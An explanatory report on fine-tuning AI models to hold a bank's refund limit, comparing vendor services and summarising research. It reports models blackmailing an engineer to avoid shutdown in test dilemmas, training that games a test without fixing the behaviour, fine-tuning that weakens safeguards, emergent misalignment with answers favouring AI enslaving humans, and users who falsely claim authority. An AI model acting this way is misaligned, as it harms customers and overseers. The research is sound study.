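A common way to train a variant cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base model's weights as they are and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the variant calculates with

**W′ = W + B × A**

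If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

An adapter that held the bank's refund limit would be a correction to one particular model's weights. A newer model has different weights, often in matrices of a different size, so the bank couldn't reuse the adapter and would have to train again from its data. Full fine-tuning changes the weights themselves and produces a complete model that can run without the original, but the bank benefits only if it has the file. With a closed model such as o4-mini, the provider keeps the file.

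Small adapters also make variants cheaper to run. *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (2026) describes a feature, which Microsoft previewed in October 2026, that runs several compatible adapters without separate computers for each. A provider that works this way has to keep the base model loaded for the variants, but it can do so after it stops selling the base model to anyone else. Microsoft continues to run variants after it retires their base models, which suggests that retiring a variant is largely a commercial decision.

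### Microsoft's longer schedule

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud platform for AI, and sets its own retirement dates. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to retire the base o4-mini on October 16, 2026, a week before OpenAI planned to. Fine-tuned versions were to run until October 16, 2027, and existing customers could train new ones until at least April 16, 2027. Variants of GPT-4.1 were to last until October 14, 2027, nine months longer than at OpenAI. The limit could have lasted almost a year longer if the bank had bought the same training for the same base model from Microsoft.

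Only existing customers get the extended training period. For models being phased out, Microsoft determines who is an existing customer by Azure subscription. A subscription qualifies if it has already deployed that version of the model, and a new subscription at the same company doesn't qualify automatically. Once Microsoft has fully retired a model, every request to it returns an error.

Microsoft has advertised these longer terms. In February 2026 an employee posting as davevoutila wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training those two models, and presented Foundry as the only place to do it.

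Microsoft's guidance is also more relevant to the bank's purpose than most. Microsoft (2026) recommends reinforcement fine-tuning where answers must follow specific business rules that a grader can check, and advises against it for style and tone. Its advice for agents applies to the handover to staff because it uses escalation as an example. If the only tool available in training triggers an escalation, the model never learns when escalating is appropriate, so it also needs a tool that checks whether the recipient is available. Microsoft tells customers to make the grader require important intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it.

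In the same April 2026 post, Microsoft announced cheaper training for o4-mini. Six days later OpenAI scheduled the model's shutdown.

In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, a newer base model, from preview to general availability, but only for customers it approves. Microsoft says that in this version the model can call the customer's tools while it reasons during training. For example, a bank could let the model look up a recorded approval before it decides on a refund. The June schedule lists February 6, 2027 as the retirement date for the base GPT-5 and gives no separate date for its variants.

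Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a more hands-on service, which the company announced as a private preview in June 2026. Microsoft engineers work with the customer to turn its documents, workflows and conventions into a simulated workplace, where models practice with virtual copies of the customer's tools. The tuned models stay inside the customer's compliance boundary, the part of the cloud where its own security and data rules apply. Only people allowed to see the underlying data can use a model trained on it.

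Microsoft also promises that the system keeps improving as it learns from each interaction. That may help with most tasks, but a restriction that passed the bank's tests in June could hold less well by September, so the bank would have to repeat its tests after each update.

Microsoft was still developing these services at the end of the year. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists training among the areas Microsoft updated in November.

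### Amazon's early checkpoints and customer-run scoring

AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* describes the two main kinds of deeper customization that Amazon sells through SageMaker AI, its service for training and running models.

Nova Forge is for customizing Amazon's own Nova models. In pre-training, a model learns from vast amounts of general text, in mid-training from more specialized material, and in post-training it learns to answer requests in the desired way. Nova Forge customers can start from checkpoints saved during any of these phases instead of from the finished model. AWS says it offers this because a model learns new subjects most readily early on. New material can also make a model lose general abilities (catastrophic forgetting), so customers can mix their own data with training data that Amazon has selected.

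An early checkpoint is mainly useful for adding knowledge, but the refund limit concerns behavior, and a model that hasn't been through post-training has had little practice in following instructions. The bank would probably do better to start from the finished, instruction-tuned Nova and use the reinforcement stage. There it can supply a remote reward function, which runs on the bank's own computers, scores the model's attempts and sends back the result. The score could depend on what happens in a simulated payment system, such as whether more than $200 left the accounts without approval.

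AWS's other offer covers models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Amazon's own Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026. Customers can choose supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning with a program or an AI judge as the grader. They can train agents with reinforcement learning over several turns of a conversation. They can also write the training procedure themselves in what AWS calls training sessions.

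Writing their own training procedure could matter to buyers when the base model rarely breaks a restriction. OpenAI's service didn't support the method Zhao and colleagues tested for such cases, but a bank with its own training specialists could try it.

AWS states that the data and custom models stay in the customer's own AWS account. This lets the bank control how long a variant of an open-weight model lasts. The lifespan of a Nova variant is less certain, because AWS does not state on the service page how long it will keep running the model.

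### Other closed models and open-weight platforms

According to Sawers, two other closed model families could still be fine-tuned through managed services in May 2026. Google offered this for Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers. A buyer should ask which versions the service accepts, since a provider can sell new models while allowing training only on old ones, as OpenAI did.

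Other services also offer open-weight models. Microsoft added four to Foundry's fine-tuning service, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B. Because GPT-OSS-20B is from OpenAI, a bank can still fine-tune an OpenAI model after the self-serve platform closes, though one much smaller than the company's flagship. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a service called Tinker in October 2025. Customers write the training procedure, Thinking Machines runs it on its own hardware, and customers can download the resulting adapter.

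| Service | Models a buyer can train | Methods | Who holds the variant's weights | After the base model retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI self-serve, closing | GPT-4.1 family; o4-mini until October 2026 | Supervised, preference; reinforcement on o4-mini only | OpenAI | Variant stops on the same schedule |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini; GPT-5 by approval | Supervised, reinforcement | Microsoft | Variant runs about a year longer; no date given for GPT-5 variants |
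| Microsoft Frontier Tuning, private preview | Microsoft's own MAI models, among others | Reinforcement in a simulated workplace | Stay inside the customer's compliance boundary | No term stated |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova, including early checkpoints | Further pre-training and mid-training, supervised, reinforcement | Customer's AWS account | No term stated |
| Amazon SageMaker AI, open-weight models | Ergo, Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen | Supervised, preference, reinforcement, customer's own procedure | Customer's AWS account | Customer can keep running it |
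| Tinker, as launched in October 2025 | Open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen | Customer's own procedure | Customer can download the adapter | Customer can run it elsewhere |

The providers describe prices mostly in relative terms. Microsoft charges less per token for o4-mini training under its Global option than under its Standard one. A developer tier uses spare capacity and takes another 50% off the global price. AWS's service page lists no prices.

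A host can stop offering even an open-weight model. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to retire its hosted copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on July 13 and a copy of Qwen3-14B, run by its partner Fireworks, on July 1. A bank with a variant of either model could move it to another host or to its own computers if it had saved both the base model and the adapter. The bank would then be responsible for running the model securely, and the variant would fall further behind newer models each year.

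### Trainable models compared with the best ones

When a provider lets customers train only older or smaller models, the bank has to choose between training a weaker model and putting the limit in a stronger model's prompt.

The models that OpenAI's customers could customize were much older than its newest ones. By the release dates on endoflife.date, o4-mini was 18 months old when it shut down, seven weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's remaining customers can use for a few more weeks, is 19 months older than GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's approved customers can train GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time Microsoft made that service generally available.

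Amazon let customers train Ergo, one of its newest models, within days of releasing it. AWS recommends Ergo for software engineering and agents, but the service page doesn't compare it with other companies' best models. Several customers quoted by AWS used Nova 2 Lite, one of the smaller Nova models.

Training can close such a gap on a narrow task. According to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a version of Microsoft's own MAI model tuned for Excel performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient. AWS quotes customers whose tuned small models beat larger general ones. These results measure task performance, not whether the models keep to a limit.

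With a prompt, GPT-6 Astra never broke the refund limit in 18 runs of Sadon and colleagues' refund and order tasks, so a variant of an older model could at best match it there. But with only 18 runs, a model that broke the limit 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no violations (0.85^18). A bank could therefore find room for improvement by testing with more runs and more difficult customers.

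The bank should compare the variant with its base model, but it should also run those tests on the provider's best model with the rule in its prompt, to learn whether the variant is worth buying. If the variant and the best model do equally well, the bank might still prefer the variant because a small model costs less per conversation, but it would have to weigh that saving against the cost of retraining each time the provider retires the model.

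## Experiments: whether a trained-in rule holds

Researchers have trained several kinds of workplace rule into open-weight models and measured how well the models kept them. Training usually cut violations sharply, but the models still broke the rules far too often for a bank to rely on training alone, especially when a user lied.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) trained a model to call software tools in a required order. Two papers trained models to share company information only with employees entitled to it: *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026). *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models to refuse topics that a company bans.

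| Study | Model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkoussy and Perez | Qwen3-4B, by reward on 300 requests | Trained procedures with new numbers | 4.8% correct | 67.5% correct |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Same model | Two procedures left out of training | 7.7% correct | 46.2% correct |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 30,897 example answers | Same kinds of question about a new fictional company | 55.3% correct | 77.0% correct |
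| Choi and colleagues | Adapters trained on seven industries | Disguised banned requests in an eighth industry | 0% refused | 60–62% refused |
| Almheiri and colleagues | Six models with 3 to 8 billion weights, 6,000 example answers | Reworded training questions | – | 76–86% correct |
| Almheiri and colleagues | Same models | New questions | – | 70–85% correct |

### A procedure trained by reward

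Elkoussy and Perez's experiment is the closest of the four to reinforcement fine-tuning, because they turned the rule itself into the grader. They wrote each procedure as a list of conditions that a program can check, for example that a citation must follow every search. Each condition has a weight, and a run's compliance score is:

**C = 1 − (weight of the broken conditions ÷ weight of all conditions)**

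This score made up half the reward. A quarter depended on the final answer, and a quarter on how closely the tool calls matched a reference sequence. The tools had names such as tool_a and did fixed arithmetic, so the model couldn't answer from memory. It produced 16 answers to each request, and training took about 317 hours on one small machine.

The improvement carried over to two procedures that the researchers had left out of training, where average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The model did about as well when familiar procedures used tools with new names. One procedure, which combined nested loops with branches, stayed at 0% correct. The untrained model couldn't complete even part of it, so training had no partial success to reward.

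A compliance score of 0.80 means that runs satisfied, on average, conditions carrying 80% of the weight, not that 80% of runs met every condition. If the bank scored its assistant this way and the approval check carried 5% of the weight, a model that skipped the check every time could still score 0.95. To tell whether the restriction holds, the bank would need to know how many runs skipped the check.

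The researchers also ran seven larger, untrained models on the full benchmark. The trained model averaged 0.775 there, beating three of the seven, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 671 billion weights. The other four scored higher, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 0.909.

Enforcing the same conditions while the model runs was often more effective than either. In one setup, software blocked a call that broke a condition and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Five of the seven models improved, with Gemma-4-31B going from 0.79 to 0.96, while the other two, which already scored high, dropped slightly. The tasks were synthetic. The researchers also trained only one model, and a larger one might gain less from the same training.

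### Rules about who may ask

Access rules resemble the refund limit more closely, because the right response depends on a fact about the request and not only on its topic. Almheiri and colleagues invented organizations with 20 roles, from the chief executive down, and trained models to answer or refuse a question depending on the asker's role. Half of the 1,000 test requests came from a role without permission. The trained models answered 24% to 50% of those requests, depending on the model and the dataset.

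On at least one of the two datasets, the models nearly always detected roles that didn't exist in the organization. Most mistakes involved real employees who weren't senior enough or slightly altered role labels. Models trained only to decide yes or no did somewhat better. The most accurate system was a small separate classifier, which was right 90% of the time but still let through 19% of the unauthorized requests.

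Absolute bans were much easier to train. When the researchers added examples about violence, cheating and politics, which no role could discuss, a yes-or-no model blocked over 99% of new requests on those subjects, although the accuracy of one of the four versions fell from 92% to 84%. The bank's limit, by contrast, depends on the amount, so the same words, "please refund this charge", call for payment at $120 and a handover at $350.

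Another of Almheiri and colleagues' tests covered users who claim authority they don't have, in requests that opened with phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this:". The yes-or-no model got 70% of these right without special training and 87% after the researchers added 100 such requests to the training data. That's a large gain from so few examples, but the test used the same kinds of trick as the training, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

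Fazlija and colleagues found much lower scores on a similar problem. Their rule allowed only an employee, the employee's supervisor and the personnel department to see that employee's data. The untrained Qwen3-8B handled 0.9% of requests from lying users correctly. Training raised this to 33.9%, so the model still failed on about two-thirds of these requests. GPT-5 nano, an untrained commercial model of similar size, came close to the trained model overall (74.7% against 77.0%) but handled only 1.9% of requests correctly when users lied.

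The training also made the model refuse some people it should have helped. Its success with supervisors who asked about their own staff fell from 92.4% to 88.7%. A larger version, Qwen3-14B, fell further, from 98.8% to 84.5%, and ended with a lower overall score than the smaller one. Almheiri and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot add or change a role after training.

### Banned topics, by prompt and by training

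Choi and colleagues, who include researchers at BMW, ran the most direct comparison of rules in a prompt with rules trained into the weights. They invented eight companies and wrote a system prompt for each that listed permitted and banned topics. The invented carmaker's assistant, for example, could discuss safety ratings but not competitors' cars.

Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered at least 97% of ordinary permitted questions properly. They refused only 13% to 40% of plainly banned requests, and 3% to 20% of requests that hid the banned topic in a hypothetical or a long story. These refusal rates probably understate what a careful buyer would get today, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier, the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and a reply had to decline openly to count as correct.

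The researchers tried three obvious fixes. Instructing the models to immediately refuse banned requests changed each tested model's score on disguised requests by less than one percentage point. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 20% to 34% but lowered Gemma 3's from 19% to 12%. Screening requests beforehand with a separate small model stopped about 97% of the plain banned requests and 54% to 61% of the disguised ones. The paper's text gives both rates as above 96%, but its results table does not. The screening model also rejected almost two-thirds of the legitimate requests that looked suspicious.

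Training worked about as well as the screen on disguised banned requests and interfered much less with permitted ones. The researchers trained adapters on seven of the industries and tested them on telecommunications. Refusals of disguised banned requests rose from 0% to 60–62%, and the models largely kept their ability to answer permitted ones.

Since the telecom company's rules weren't in the training data, the models can't have memorized them. They had probably learned to follow a list of banned topics more closely, whatever was on it. This supports training the bank's variant to follow whatever limit the prompt states. Choi and colleagues also mention CoSA, a method with a similar aim that lets a company set its safety rules through a configuration at run time. But their own evidence comes from one held-out industry, and about four in ten disguised requests still got through.

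Whether such training works depends on the mix of examples. In one test in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), models trained on about 700 examples, all of them refusals, went on to refuse nearly every request, harmful or harmless. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which trains models to answer or refuse database questions, uses a dataset of about half permitted requests and half denied ones. A bank that trained an assistant only on transcripts of handovers would likely end up with one that never pays a refund.

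A buyer can also train the rule into a separate guard model that inspects the agent's proposed actions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) builds training cases for such guards from 698 simulated software environments, with both compliant and violating calls in each policy family. Training lowered the share of attacks that got past the guard, including in scenario groups that had supplied no training data. All the scenarios came from the same collection, so a company's own systems might differ more from the training data than those groups did. The bank can keep a guard when it switches to a newer main model, which it can't do with a trained variant.

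### Stronger models and unfamiliar pressure

These trained models were all small or weak by late-2026 standards, and a bank could buy a stronger one instead. In *Business Arena* (2026), AI agents run a simulated online shop and pay fines if they trade without required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 incurred no fines. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650 in fines, and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750. The differences between these models were larger than the effect of training in most of the experiments.

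Stronger models still have weaknesses that an approval test may miss. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared twelve models under identical conditions. Their compliance rates spanned 46 percentage points, and all twelve gave way to operational urgency. The models seem to treat a deadline as a legitimate reason to set a rule aside, whereas they might recognize an ordinary trick as an attack. A customer whose rent is due tonight puts the same pressure on the bank's assistant, and the deadline is often real. The paper concludes that better prompts alone can't solve the problem, which is a reason to try training or to keep the limit in a gate.

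Some models, including Gemini and Gemma, weigh a rule against the penalty for breaking it and may treat a stated fine as a business expense. The paper recommends leaving the amounts out of prompts for those models.

Other violations come from missing information. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) opens with an assistant that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer at a colleague's request. The folder contains a confidential headcount plan that the personnel department had put there temporarily. Nothing the assistant could see revealed this, so neither a prompt nor training would have prevented the violation. Similarly, a bank's custom model can't act on a supervisor's approval that nobody entered in the system.

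Much of the work on training customer-service agents uses the τ-bench family of tests, whose scores are hard to interpret. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, trains agents with reinforcement learning on conversations with users and tests them on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task in the newer τ²-bench requires the agent either to refuse a forbidden request or to make a permitted change correctly. An agent can raise its overall score by handling product exchanges better while still granting just as many forbidden refunds, so the bank would need the score on the refusal tasks alone.

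### Bridgewater's document study

The best-known claim that a customized model beats a well-prompted frontier model comes from Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund. It published the study on June 30, 2026 together with Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service it had used. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from investors' daily work:

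- deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor
- deciding whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates
- deciding whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
- telling recurring reports from those with new analysis, and finding where that analysis ends
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email

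An answer counted as correct if it matched the one Bridgewater's investors gave. With a prompt that only stated the task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy. The investors then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some tasks. They replaced the yes-or-no question about articles with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock listing, for example, is financially relevant but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s. Software that automatically searches for better prompts did not raise it further.

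Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that GPT-5.5 achieved the best result from a prompt, 78.2%. Investors had set 80% as the minimum for a system they would trust in daily work.

Bridgewater turned to training because its investors couldn't put all of their judgment into words. It first bought labels from vendors whose staff weren't investment experts, and models trained on them did poorly because many labels were wrong. Having experts recheck every label would have been expensive, so Bridgewater trained a model on the vendors' labels and ran it on the same examples. Where the model's answer differed from the vendor's label, either the example was hard or the label was wrong, so Bridgewater sent only those cases to the experts. The researchers scored the final model on held-out data.

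The base model, the open-weight Qwen3-235B, began at 44.8%. Standard reinforcement learning raised it to 73.5%, which was still below GPT-5.5 with a good prompt. Three changes to the procedure raised it to 84.7%.

The researchers alternated between tasks, giving each batch of training data to one task in turn. They also changed the limits on how strongly a single update can push the weights. The third change subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model, called the student, moved away from an earlier copy of itself, called the teacher:

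**r = reward − β × average of (log p_student − log p_teacher)**

Here p_student and p_teacher are the probabilities that the two copies give to each piece of the student's answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher, but only if it had just reached its highest validation accuracy so far. OpenAI's self-serve settings lacked this kind of penalty.

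To measure the contribution of each change, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Training procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 84.7% |
| Teacher stays fixed as the base model | 81.6% |
| Without the changed update limits | 74.6% |
| Without the teacher penalty | 72.4% |
| Without alternating tasks | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with the best prompt, for comparison | 78.2% |

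The trained model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and cost 13.8 times less per task to run, but leaving out any one of the three main changes put it behind GPT-5.5. A buyer using a standard recipe with the same data and base model would probably have concluded that prompting was better.

The result is good evidence that training can capture judgment that experts struggle to write down. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, its own version of the post, Bridgewater credits its investors' labels rather than public financial text. OpenAI had recommended reinforcement fine-tuning for this situation, where experts agree and leading models struggle. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. The comparison also predates GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so the lead over the best prompted model may have shrunk.

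The study is weak evidence about restrictions. The model sorted documents and couldn't act on anything, nobody tried to persuade it to change an answer, and the held-out test covered the same six tasks as the training. An error rate of 15.3% is acceptable when an error means a missed article, but a refund assistant with that rate would mishandle about one oversized request in seven. The reason for Bridgewater's success also doesn't apply to the $200 limit, which anyone at the bank can state in a sentence. It would apply better to a duty such as acting in the customer's best interest, if the bank's experts agreed on enough individual cases.

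### Training on the test and training on reasons

A trained rule has to hold in situations the bank did not anticipate. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's efforts to stop its own models from misbehaving. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to the company's summary, as quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely.

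Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary, reports that training on good responses to dilemmas like those in the test cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. Including the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3%.

Another dataset, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, looked much less like the test. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, training on similar scenarios suppressed the tested behavior without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. The test score improved but became a worse predictor of how the model would behave elsewhere.

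A bank could make the same mistake with its refund rule. If it wrote 500 transcripts in which customers claim a supervisor's approval, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100, a perfect score would show little about how the model responds when a customer cites a court order or a dying relative. The bank would do better to include the reasons for the rule in the training answers, for example that a second person checks large payments because fraudsters ask for them. It would also do better to have someone who hasn't seen the training data write the final test.

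The lesson may apply only partly to customers' restrictions. A model can work out from general ethics why blackmail is wrong, but it can't reason its way to a limit of $200 instead of $250. Training on reasons could teach the variant to take a stated limit seriously under pressure, but the prompt would have to supply the figure. Anthropic also had full control over the training of its own models, which few customers have.

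The stage of training at which the reasons appear may also matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a written set of values before giving them the usual examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The method also substantially reduced blackmail-type misbehavior. Customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform could not train models at that stage, but Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers start from a model at about that point.

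OpenAI had less success with a similar method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made it behave worse in settings that resembled the documents. The effect tended to disappear after reasoning training, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, where documents about well-behaved AI gave about the same scores as documents about badly behaved AI. If a leading developer struggles to make such training carry over, a customer with a few hundred examples should expect the same trouble.

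### What a clean test can certify

Suppose the bank's variant passes a test of 1,000 oversized refund requests without a single violation. The true violation rate could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails can easily get through 1,000 cases. If it breaks the limit with probability p each time, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean test with n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

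**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

For 1,000 cases this is 0.3%, which could mean up to 300 violations in 100,000 uses.

| Clean test cases | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | 15,300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row covers GPT-6 Astra, which committed no violations on the refund and order tasks in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark. One violation in 1,000 cases would raise the upper limit on its violation rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

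These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so the variant's true failure rate may be much lower. Requiring a perfect score can also mislead. A variant that breaks the limit only once in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of a clean test, so the bank would reject it almost two times in three.

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Suppose 5% of the bank's conversations involve a request above $200. A random sample of 1,000 conversations then contains about 50 such requests. If the model violates the rule in none of them, the result is still compatible with a violation rate of 5.8%, which could mean about 290 improper refunds per 100,000 conversations. If the bank instead tests 1,000 requests above $200 and finds no violations, the highest compatible rate falls to 0.3%, or about 15 improper refunds per 100,000 conversations.

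The formula assumes that test cases are independent and resemble real use. If an AI model writes the 1,000 requests by rewording 50 originals, the test may be little more informative than one with 50 independent cases. Customers also break the independence assumption when they reuse or share a wording that gets past the rule. Adversarial tests come closer to real use. For example, *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* checks models against 300 custom policies from 30 industries in conversations of several turns.

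Repeated testing also weakens the result. Suppose the bank compares 20 versions of its variant, each with a true violation rate of 0.3%, and keeps one that gets through 1,000 cases with no violations. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%, even though all 20 are equally good. The bank would need to test the version it chose on a fresh set of cases.

Finally, the checker's error rate has to be lower than the violation rate it measures. Choi and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 95.4% of replies, so disagreements were about 15 times as common as violations would be at a rate of 0.3%. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots on requests that involve several company rules at once, finds that error estimates vary with the judge. A program can count improper refunds exactly, but for rules about what an assistant may say,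 people would have to review the flagged replies and a sample of the rest.

The software gate compares one number with another, so its boundary needs far less testing. Refunds of $199.99, $200 and $200.01 are enough to check that the bank has set it correctly.

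## Experiments: what else changes when a customer trains a model

Training a model on refunds adjusts the same weights that make it decline to help with fraud. A bank that trains a model to follow its $200 refund limit may therefore also change behavior that its training data doesn't cover. Researchers have found that some trained models became more willing to help with harmful requests, while others turned away people they should have served.

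### Safeguards after harmless training

Two months after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether harmless data could weaken the safeguards a developer had trained into a model. They used public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers to train GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and to train the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the worst rating.

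| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The cause may be that new training overwrites the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful makes it less ready to refuse. Safety consistently declined more for fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, and fraud is probably the one a bank would worry about most. Bigger weight changes per update and smaller batches generally made the decline worse, so a bank that increases the training strength to make its rule stick may weaken the model's other safeguards.

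Later work found that the choice of harmless examples matters a great deal. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues compared two sets of 100 harmless examples in 2024. The model complied with 13% of harmful requests after training on a random set, and with more than 70% after training on a set the researchers had picked for its expected effect. An honest bank wouldn't pick such a set on purpose, but its transcripts aren't a random sample either, since they all come from one kind of conversation. Reading them for offensive content wouldn't show whether they are safe to train on, because harmless examples can get past toxicity filters entirely, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

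One defense is to mix in examples of refused harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of these to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) describes a filter that scores each harmless training example by how far it shifts the model's internal state toward compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than the models they started from. The filter needs access to a model's internals, so only a provider or a buyer with an open-weight model could use it.

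OpenAI was already screening customers' training files in 2023. The screen flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted, although GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst rating. By 2026 OpenAI also tested each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocked those that failed. For an honest customer, this test matters more than the screen, because a training file of, for example, polite refund conversations contains nothing to flag. A bank that trains an open-weight model on its own computers has neither check unless it builds them itself.

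### Emergent misalignment

Harmless training can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training it on one narrow kind of bad work can even make it give harmful answers to innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. According to the summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security holes. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

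In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI argues that a model learns many types of character from its training text, and that training on wrong answers can bring out a careless or malicious one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in a pattern of GPT-4o's internal activity that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the trained variants.

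The same researchers found that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including law, health and personal finance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Each field produced broad misalignment, which they defined as malicious intent toward humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, while training on correct answers to the same requests produced none.

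Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to what a buyer of reinforcement fine-tuning does. They trained o3-mini, a close predecessor of o4-mini, with an AI grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. Broad misalignment appeared in many of these fields and grew as training went on. The grader gave the model only a score for each answer and no examples of malicious talk to copy, so they suspect that training draws on something the model already contains. Some trained models mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning.

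Those graders rewarded wrong answers by design. A bank would reward them only by accident, for instance by using an AI judge that gives high marks to any reply that calms the customer, including a false promise. It is uncertain how often the judge would have to make that mistake before the model became misaligned, but Wang and colleagues measured the equivalent for training on example answers. In sets of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. At 5%, the toxic-persona pattern had already grown stronger, though the behavioral test still detected no misalignment. A bank that trains on old support transcripts should therefore have someone check a sample of them for wrong advice, even if every transcript is polite.

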